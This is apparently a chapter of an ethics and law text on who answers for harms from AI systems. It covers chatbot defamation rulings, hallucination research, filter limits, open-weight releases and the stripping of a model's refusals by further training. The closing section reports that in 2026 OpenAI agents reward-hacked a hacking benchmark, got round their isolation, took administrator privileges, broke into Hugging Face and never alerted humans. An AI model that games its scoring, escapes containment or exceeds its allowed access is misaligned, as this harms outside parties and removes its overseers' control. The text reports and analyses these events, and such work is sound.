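Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, so people can demand correction only of what the chatbot writes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said later that year that this depends on how likely it is that someone can extract personal data from the model. On Hamburg's view, noyb's worry about what remains inside the model has no legal basis, but OpenAI would still have to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation.

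Developers can block individual outputs without changing what the model has learned or its tendency to make a false statement. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal when he had exposed the crime. Such a filter reliably blocks the name, but it also blocks answers about everyone else who shares it, and it misses answers that describe the mayor without naming him.

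### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the first defamation suit against OpenAI to reach a judgment. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The real suit did not mention him. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

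In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could make mistakes and that it could not open the link, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he had no evidence of either. He had suffered no loss. He had also not asked OpenAI for a correction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

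Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a system it knew would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been, which is a fair objection to a claim for damages. But the ruling decided little about people in Holmen's position, since the only person who read the accusation against Walters did not believe it.

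### The Munich judgment against Google

Google's search engine now often places an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model, above the usual links. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a certain Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam". The overviews for that search described the firm as known for dubious business practices. They also connected it and one of its subsidiaries with disreputable firms they had nothing to do with, citing a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

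On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is provisional, and Google has said it will appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor, which has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable, for the following reasons:

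- The overviews answered the query in their own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so they were Google's own statements.
- Only Google could influence the AI it offered and the algorithms behind it.
- Google could check an overview against the pages on which it was based.
- People can find their way around the internet with ordinary links, so the overviews are dispensable.

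Under this branch of German law, an order to stop does not require fault, so the court didn't need to ask whether Google had been careless.

Google replied that users can follow the links and know better than to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, for which publishers are liable even if the article says something different. It added that the overviews would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) gives the example of a friend who confidently gives wrong directions, later points out that he had said nobody is perfect, and still owes an apology. Boyd describes Google as relying on a printed warning to double-check responses, but the court found no notice in the overviews themselves that they were unreliable. A clear warning might have helped Google a little, but it would not have answered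 the court's point about usefulness.

The judges also considered whom else a firm could sue. The owners of the linked pages had not made the statements, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a firm facing a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove would have no remedy against anyone. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but the court drew the opposite conclusion, that Google had to answer for the statements because nobody else could.

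Google could also show that the overviews had changed and no longer contained the disputed text. But by its own account, it could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the text again, and the court treated this as a reason to order a correction.

Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under other German laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal, so the Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter. Vetrugno concludes that liability depends on control. Google had not chosen the sentences about the publishers, so this is right only if control means power over the system and over the decision to offer it.

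### One statement under three norms

| | GDPR, as noyb applies it | Georgia defamation law | German law on company reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | individuals only | individuals and companies | companies |
| Is fault necessary? | not for correction | yes | not for an order to stop |
| What the claimant wanted | correction and a fine | money | an order to stop |
| Effect of users' ability to check | none | helped OpenAI | none |
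| Result | no published decision by summer 2025 | OpenAI won | mostly granted, not final |

The Munich court noted that the publishers could not have used the GDPR because they are companies. Walters might well have won an order in Munich, where he would not have needed to prove carelessness or loss. In Georgia the publishers would have had to prove carelessness, but they would have had better evidence than Walters, because their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and a search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

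The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Georgia case concerned compensation for past statements, while the Munich case concerned an order about future ones, and it is reasonable to demand more proof before making a company pay than before making it stop. German law also requires fault for ordinary damages. A developer that took every care may therefore owe Holmen no money but still have to prevent its chatbot from calling him a murderer again.

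### Why models guess, and how they can abstain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues explain why false statements about people are so common. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They first compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Judging is easier, because developers could use a model that reliably wrote only true statements to tell true statements from false ones. They conclude that the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate of misjudgements. A model can judge the spelling of words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot judge a birthday missing from its training text because birthdays follow no pattern.

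The paper estimates the number of missing birthdays using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact is not in the sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate applies to a model after general training but before fine-tuning, and assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the text it learned from. Private individuals such as Holmen rarely appear in that text more than once or twice, if at all.

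None of this makes false answers inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Kalai and his colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, and a model that is right with probability *p* can expect

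*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer one abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while the share of right answers fell only from 24% to 22%. That is a large improvement, but the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

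OpenAI's defence is weaker because the company can train a model to respond that it has no information about Holmen, even if it cannot train the model to give his biography accurately. This response would remove most of the harm, although it would not be a correction.

### What a perfect filter would require

A developer might also check each answer before the user sees it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a limit on such checks. Their "guard" is a program that reads the prompt and the answer, then blocks the answer or lets it through. A perfect guard blocks every answer that breaks a given rule and passes all others. If the model can produce every finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it.

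An algorithm that decides whether any given text breaks the rule could serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would provide such an algorithm. Because the model can produce every text, a computer can search through prompts and random draws until it finds a combination that yields the text in question. It can then give the prompt and the text to the guard, whose output shows whether the text breaks the rule. An undecidable rule therefore cannot have a perfect guard. Any guard that blocks every violation of an undecidable rule also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

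An algorithm can check any text against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether a sentence of arithmetic is false or whether a program would perform a harmful action.

The result has limited bearing on real disputes. Chatbots limit the length of their answers, and for any fixed limit a perfect guard exists, although no general method produces one. The theorem also does not account for how often each text occurs, so a guard could misjudge infinitely many texts and still almost never make an error in use. Nobody has shown that the rule "do not call Holmen a murderer" is undecidable. Developers find it hard to enforce in practice because people can word the accusation in so many ways.

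Kalai and his colleagues estimate how often an unfiltered model will be wrong about facts without a pattern. Amer and colleagues show that for some rules no filter is right every time, but their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. Under either result, a developer can still avoid a particular false statement by giving up some true ones. Großmann (2026) similarly concedes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that proving nobody can verify a model's behaviour in general does not show that every restricted case is hard.

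Amer and colleagues consider it a moral failure to shed responsibility, whether by promising perfect filtering or by using its impossibility as an excuse. They recommend replacing rules such as "never output X", where X depends on meaning, with a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use. This would suit a regulator that supervises millions of answers better than it would suit Holmen, because even with a low average error rate, the next person who looks him up could still read the false claim that he killed his children.

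### Ought implies can

The principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers associate with Kant, is related to the Roman maxim from which Ropohl starts. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and OpenAI cannot correct its model, then OpenAI seems to have no duty to correct it.

Whether this follows depends on how one states the duty. Let S stand for "the company offers the service", C for "the company corrects false statements" and O for "it is obligatory that".

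- Narrow reading: S → O(C). A company that offers the service has a duty to correct.
- Wide reading: O(S → C), which is equivalent to O(not-S or C). A company has a duty either to correct or not to offer the service.

If C is impossible, the duty lapses on the narrow reading but survives on the wide reading, because the company can still satisfy it by not offering the service. Both readings are compatible with "ought implies can".

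The wide reading is more convincing when people cause their own inability. A driver whose brakes have failed cannot stop at a crossing, but that does not permit someone who knows the brakes are broken to drive through. The narrow reading would also reward bad design, since a company could escape the duty to correct by building a system that makes correction impossible.

The Munich court in effect adopted the wide reading when it relied on the fact that nobody needs the overviews. Google claimed at the hearing that such liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence. The Georgia court was closer to the narrow reading, because it required only reasonable care and did not treat known errors as a reason to withdraw the product.

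Taken strictly, the wide reading is too demanding. Newspapers and encyclopaedias also make mistakes they cannot rule out, and few people would want to close them. However, they can correct a mistake once they know of it, so that it does not appear in the next edition. The reading is also more moderate if the duty is only to avoid offering the service *in that form*. OpenAI would then not have to withdraw ChatGPT because of the Holmen case. It could have the chatbot decline questions about private individuals, or answer them only from web pages that it cites. Google had an easier task than OpenAI because its overviews already drew on web pages that it could check them against.

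Blocking an answer can also do harm, as Amer and colleagues stress. Google's later overviews included a helpful warning not to confuse the publishers with the disreputable firm, which users would not have seen if Google had simply blocked the publishers' names. A filter that blocked all discussion of fraud would also protect real fraudsters.

### A fault that comes with the design

Resnik argues that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers build large language models. His example is the word "nurse". A nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first statement is true by definition, while the other two happen to be true of most nurses today. In many settings it would be wrong to act on the last, for instance by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.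 But a model trained to predict text learns all three the same way, from which words occur together, and nothing in that training marks the last as objectionable.

Resnik thinks fine-tuning on human preferences does not remove the problem. The people who give the feedback have their own biases, and norms change. Developers also keep the model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it can start to write gibberish that scores well. Resnik cites evidence that models which describe African Americans positively when asked about them directly still show prejudice against their dialect.

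He may understate how well developers can separate unwanted patterns from others. OpenAI's researchers found a feature linked to malicious answers and weakened it, so at least some unwanted patterns are distinct enough to alter. Still, the dialect finding is good evidence that a repair can hide a bias without removing it.

If Resnik is right, both readings of the duty give poor results. The narrow reading frees developers of language models from any duty to avoid discrimination, precisely because the fault is so deep-seated, and the wide reading forbids them to offer language models at all. Resnik does not call for such a ban, but he wants researchers to reconsider the design, for example by building systems that separate a word's lasting meaning from what people associate with it. That is a forward-looking duty, and developers can fulfil it even while today's models remain biased.

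Abstention also helps less here than it would have helped Holmen. A chatbot can leave out a false accusation, but bias usually appears only as a pattern across many answers, each of which may look acceptable. A model that ranks job applicants also cannot abstain from ranking them. The duty not to offer a service in a certain form should therefore depend on the use, because a biased model may be harmless when it corrects spelling and unacceptable when it selects people for interviews.

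### Which remaining errors are acceptable

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, offer a way to decide between such uses. They write about robots that keep learning after release, and argue that nobody can fully align such machines with human values. They do not conclude that people must put up with the failures. A playground can never be perfectly safe, but its builders can limit how far a child can fall and what the child lands on. The risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable, they propose, only if it meets three conditions:

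1. It is limited, in view of how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it may affect and whether anyone can undo it.
2. It is justified, in view of who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress.
3. People can revise the assessment when circumstances change.

If developers cannot credibly limit the risk, they should consider not releasing the system.

By this standard, getting someone's birthday wrong is usually acceptable if the company fixes or blocks the error on request. Falsely claiming that someone committed murder is unacceptable even if it happens much less often, because it can destroy the person's reputation and the damage is hard to undo. The person whose birthday is wrong could object that the GDPR gives them a right to accuracy even when the error is minor. The proposal is a moral standard for deciding what to release and does not replace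 a legal right.

Warnings don't satisfy the condition about who accepts the risk. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is addressed to its users, who at least chose to use it. Holmen bore the risk of what other users might read about him without being asked. A warning may make readers more sceptical, as it did with Riehl, but it can't count as the consent of the person described.

The proposal is less definite about how much risk is too much. It was also easier to formulate for robots, whose makers can confine them to a suitable place, than for a chatbot that answers questions about anybody. It still improves on both readings of "ought implies can", because it makes the duty depend on the size and distribution of the remaining harm rather than on whether perfection is possible.

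People also have to find out about the statements before they can seek redress. Holmen discovered the accusation only because he asked about himself, and anyone else who asked the same question would have read the answer in private. Even people who find out may struggle to reach the company. When the publishers' lawyers emailed Google, it replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February, three weeks after their first letter, Google asked for more information.

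## Model weights that cannot be recalled once published

Google could change its overviews, and OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o, because each company ran the model itself. A developer loses this power when it publishes a model's weights, the numerical values of the parameters set by training. Anyone can then download the file, run the model on their own computers and train it further. The developer no longer sees what people ask the model or what it answers. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't force them to switch or to delete the copies they have.

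### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI had to decide whether to give up control of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT, by publishing its weights. Early that year it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it released a medium version in May, a large one in August and an extra-large one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

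OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, but each one provided evidence for deciding whether to release the next model. In August OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, unless misuse of the model it had just released or a partner's findings changed its mind. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts on a scale of ten. The medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the extra-large one 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI published the largest model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

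Withholding a model protects people only while nobody else can build or steal it. CSET reports that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. Theft or carelessness can end that protection sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted computers in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, whereas research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years. A developer whose weights are leaked has not chosen to give up control, but it may still be at fault for guarding them badly.

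### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a language model in two sizes. Other developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that determined attackers will train the model further instead of using it as released. The OpenAI team therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security before anyone outside the company could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch.

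Further training easily brought the model's refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. On a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the retrained model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would not have revealed this ability.

Making the model more skilled was harder. The retrained model was slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, whose weights it keeps private, below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In computer security the extra training made little difference, and the model completed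 none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would substantially advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

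These tests are much better evidence than refusal rates, but they estimate the worst case and do not set an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Their estimate also dates from August 2025. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss then can apply better training methods to the same file years later, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that small increases can add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best open model so far. After ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points, yet each developer can truthfully claim to have added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. The comparison also lets developers make the same excuse as in Beckers's case of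 the two snipers, that the harm would have happened anyway.

### Giving up the power to correct

A developer might reply to a complaint about a published model that it would gladly correct the fault but no longer can. The argument from self-imposed inability rejects this excuse:

1. A developer that runs its own model can monitor, correct and withdraw it.
2. When it publishes the weights, it gives up that power and knows that it can't get it back.
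3. People who knowingly make themselves unable to do something cannot cite that inability as an excuse for not doing it.
4. The developer therefore cannot excuse harm from the published model by saying that it could no longer correct it.

The intentional-modifiability condition leads to the same conclusion if the period T is long enough. After publication, the developer can do nothing that reliably changes what a stranger's copy of the model will write. But if T includes the weeks before publication, the developer could have withheld the weights. Holding it responsible on this ground is a form of tracing. This case avoids part of the usual difficulty with tracing because the developer knows it is giving up control when it publishes, even though it may be unable to foresee what harm the model will do.

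*When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses a study by Widder and colleagues of an open-source project that produces deepfake software, which can make realistic fake videos of real people. Participants excused themselves by saying that their software licence, the GNU General Public License, did not allow them to control what others did with the program. Widder and colleagues point out that the programmers had chosen open source themselves. Those who joined later had less choice, because anyone who builds on code under this licence must use the same licence for the result, but they could still have declined to work on deepfakes.

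However, the third premise is too strong. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother will be unable to give it to her son if he needs one ten years later. She gave up that ability knowingly, but nobody would blame her, because she had an excellent reason. The premise should therefore make an exception for people who were justified in giving up the power. With this change, the argument shows that the developer of an open model must defend the decision to publish, and cannot simply say that it is now unable to stop the harm. It no longer shows that every such developer is at fault for the harm its model does.

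That defence has to meet a higher standard than the defence of an ordinary launch, because mistakes last longer. Suppose a fault in a chatbot harms ten people a day. A developer that withdraws the chatbot after four days, as OpenAI did with its April update, has harmed 40 people. Now suppose the developer has published the weights and people go on using them for two years. Even if a corrected version appears after four days and nine users in ten switch to it immediately, the old copies will harm one person a day for the remaining 726 days. The total is

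4 × 10 + 726 × 1 = 766 people,

or about 19 times as many. Testing before publication has to make up for this difference, unless the benefits of publishing are large enough to outweigh it.

### Free users, outside repairs and published knowledge

The developer of a published model and a user who trains it to help with crimes can both bear responsibility for those crimes, which Lenk calls co-responsibility. Developers can object that the user acted freely. This is a good reason to blame the user most, but it does not excuse the developer entirely. OpenAI spent considerable effort finding out what attackers might do with gpt-oss, which would have been pointless if the attackers' free choices relieved it of all responsibility.

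The objection also does not cover faults that the developer built in. If someone runs a published model unchanged and it flatters people as GPT-4o did, no later wrongdoer caused the flattery.

Participants in the deepfake project objected more broadly that software is merely a tool and the ethics of each use are up to the user. Grodzinsky and colleagues reply that this would free the developers of every technology from responsibility for how people use it. They compare two programmers. One writes software for taking over heart pacemakers without authorisation, and someone else uses it to kill. The other works on general machine-learning software, which someone later uses in a clearly harmful way. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the first programmer directly culpable for the deaths, while the second may only be morally entangled in Goetze's sense. The developer's responsibility depends on how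 specifically the tool is suited to the harm, a view Ropohl shared when he distinguished specialised products from general ones.

A better argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can then find and repair faults. Schreiber and Goldstein needed open models to discover when narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, and Jose and Stastny used one to test a remedy. Closed models such as GPT-4o give outsiders much less access, but their developers benefit from such research too.

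But finding a fault is easier than removing it. A researcher who repairs one copy of a model does not repair the others, and people who want the model to misbehave will not install the repair. Openness therefore helps most with faults that users want to remove, such as invented facts, and least with deliberate misuse. It can justify publishing a model whose main danger is error, but does little to justify publishing one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

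Developers also compare themselves to scientists, who do not usually answer for every use of what they publish. The comparison has some basis in how the field works. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation, Shevlane explains that researchers share models so that others can check and build on their results. The best description of a model is the model itself, including its parameter values. Under the rules of scientific publishing, authors can demand a citation but have no right to stop others from using their ideas.

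Shevlane also recognises the flaw in the comparison. AI researchers share machines that other people can use, but these machines have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because the field treats them as scientific knowledge. A chemist who reads about a new reaction still needs skill, materials and a laboratory to carry it out, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it. OpenAI respected this difference when Wallace and colleagues published a general account of how they had made gpt-oss more dangerous but withheld the weights of the resulting models.

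### Dividing responsibility with those who adapt a model

Many people who download a model change it before they use it or pass it on. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf proposed the Software Responsibility Attribution System to decide how far the original developer shares responsibility for what happens next. Under its "fixed history" model, the developer has limited responsibility for later uses. Under its "chained history" model, the developer shares responsibility for what others do or build with the software, whether good or bad.

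A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, belongs under fixed history, and its developer has little responsibility for the programs people translate with it. Software that matches a tiny DNA sample to known people belongs under chained history because it handles sensitive data and has one special purpose. The choice depends on how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much its developer knows about or controls future users, and whether its purpose is general or special.

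Grodzinsky and colleagues apply these features to AI. Risk, sensitive data and lack of control over users all favour chained history, generality favours fixed history, and closeness to the hardware makes no difference. They conclude that open-source developers have *more* responsibility because they have less control over who uses their work.

This seems to reverse the intentional-modifiability condition. The reversal makes sense if the developer chose to do without control, because a careful person takes more precautions before a step they cannot undo. But lack of control cannot determine responsibility by itself, since someone who writes a compiler does not know who will use it either. The system has no rule for weighing one feature against another, so two people could apply it to gpt-oss and reach different answers, which makes it more useful as a list of things to consider than as a test.

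The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must, for example, document the model and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", they must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

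The Commission counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. An invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

and a modifier becomes a provider above a third of that, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text. It uses

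6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP,

or 0.001% of the original computation. It would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If the hospital does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, a substitute threshold applies, which is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The hospital would then become a provider at about 56 billion tokens, one sixtieth of the previous figure. Oddly, this makes a modifier's duties depend on how much the original developer disclosed, though this hospital is far below either threshold.

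The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers currently reach the threshold. Those who do must account only for their own changes. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when someone else makes a smaller modification. The exception is when a company puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark.

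The threshold measures how much work went into a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The researchers who made GPT-4o malicious used 6,000 examples of insecure code. At 500 tokens per example, that would be 3 million tokens, far fewer than the hospital in the example used. Removing a model's refusals also takes only a little further training. Someone who deliberately removes them may have no duties as a provider, while a company that spends heavily on improving a model's Finnish may have many.

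The guidelines allow some flexibility to avoid this result because they call the threshold indicative and require an assessment of each case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and limits provider status "specifically" to modifications above one third, though neither document binds the courts.

The Commission justifies the rule partly by appealing to the knowledge condition. It reasons that the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change that risk. But the insecure-code experiments showed that a small modification can be just as surprising. The removal of refusals, however, is entirely foreseeable, so the original developer should plan for it however little computation the removal takes. If the developer fails to do so, both the developer and the person who removed the refusals can be responsible,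 which a rule about who counts as the provider may obscure.

The guidelines affect who must answer to regulators but not who must compensate a victim, because they do not apply to liability law. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal questions on 24 August.

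### Safeguards that survive further training

Later modification would pose less risk if developers' safeguards were hard to remove. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so one alternative is to keep that knowledge out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), cited by Wallace and colleagues, argues that filtering the training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open models.

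OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with about the same general ability that had not gone through the same cuts. They trained both models in the same way to stop refusing requests. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two did about equally well.

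One possible explanation is that halving a dataset removes few facts completely. If a fact appears in ten documents and the developer drops each document with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one of them remains is

1 − (1/2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 99.9%.

If this explanation is right, the result is evidence against thinning out the data but not against removing a dangerous subject thoroughly. Thorough removal would also take out some knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need, because it overlaps with the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

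Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. They did not test this by restoring the documents they had filtered out, and they list this omission as a reason they may have underestimated the danger. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from looking things up on the internet, which a developer cannot filter. Much of the retrained model's improvement in biology came from a web-browsing tool.

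Other researchers are trying to build models that resist training towards certain tasks, or at least make that training more expensive. Even a safeguard that only raises the cost would help, since it would stop people with little money or skill, who greatly outnumber attackers with millions of dollars to spend. But the developer has to estimate before publishing how long the safeguard will last, and cannot strengthen it in copies already downloaded.

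Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues, and that developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing such models safely. Until those methods work, a developer has a strong reason to withhold the weights if its own tests show that a retrained model would reach that level, because it could not plausibly claim later that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

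## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still switch the model off. OpenAI could do this in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the models out. In June another OpenAI model had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI took longer to notice that. In both cases the models ran as agents, meaning they pursued a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

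### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It relied instead on isolation, which was meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

The isolation failed on 8 July, the day after OpenAI resumed its security tests. The research group METR later sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted until 13 July. They copied private data and four private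 code repositories.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and that it never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

### What the agents were looking for

Many of the tasks in ExploitGym seem to be impossible. It has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could score well only by cheating.

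METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer. They therefore searched for information about the program, and expected to find some at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not installed such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

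METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported the same in July. METR examined a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, while about 30% were looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and METR did not have time to check the results in detail.

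The disagreement over motive has little effect on OpenAI's responsibility, because both motives are forms of reward hacking, which OpenAI calls a long-standing problem. The company had reason to expect cheating, though perhaps not on this scale.

The agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did so.

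METR's account is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI influenced what it could cover. OpenAI set the dates, could remove any non-public information, and agreed with METR to exclude OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. METR also acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

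### Warnings before the attack

The agents had behaved in similar ways for two months. In May, during training, some began leaving each other notes in a shared software store. Late that month, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

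On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. The company took the store offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

Those repairs were modifications at the level of particular acts. They closed the routes that OpenAI had found but did not change the model's disposition to look for others. That disposition had grown during training, because some agents had received a reward after getting around an obstacle in a forbidden way.

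Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair for the notes in May, since an odd message between two agents looks harmless. It is much less convincing for 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents in a test of hacking skills had taken over part of its own infrastructure, yet let such tests start again two days later.

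OpenAI learnt of the attack partly by chance. While looking into a separate alarm of 19 July, its investigators found some login details. The company asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learnt that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Tracking and tracing

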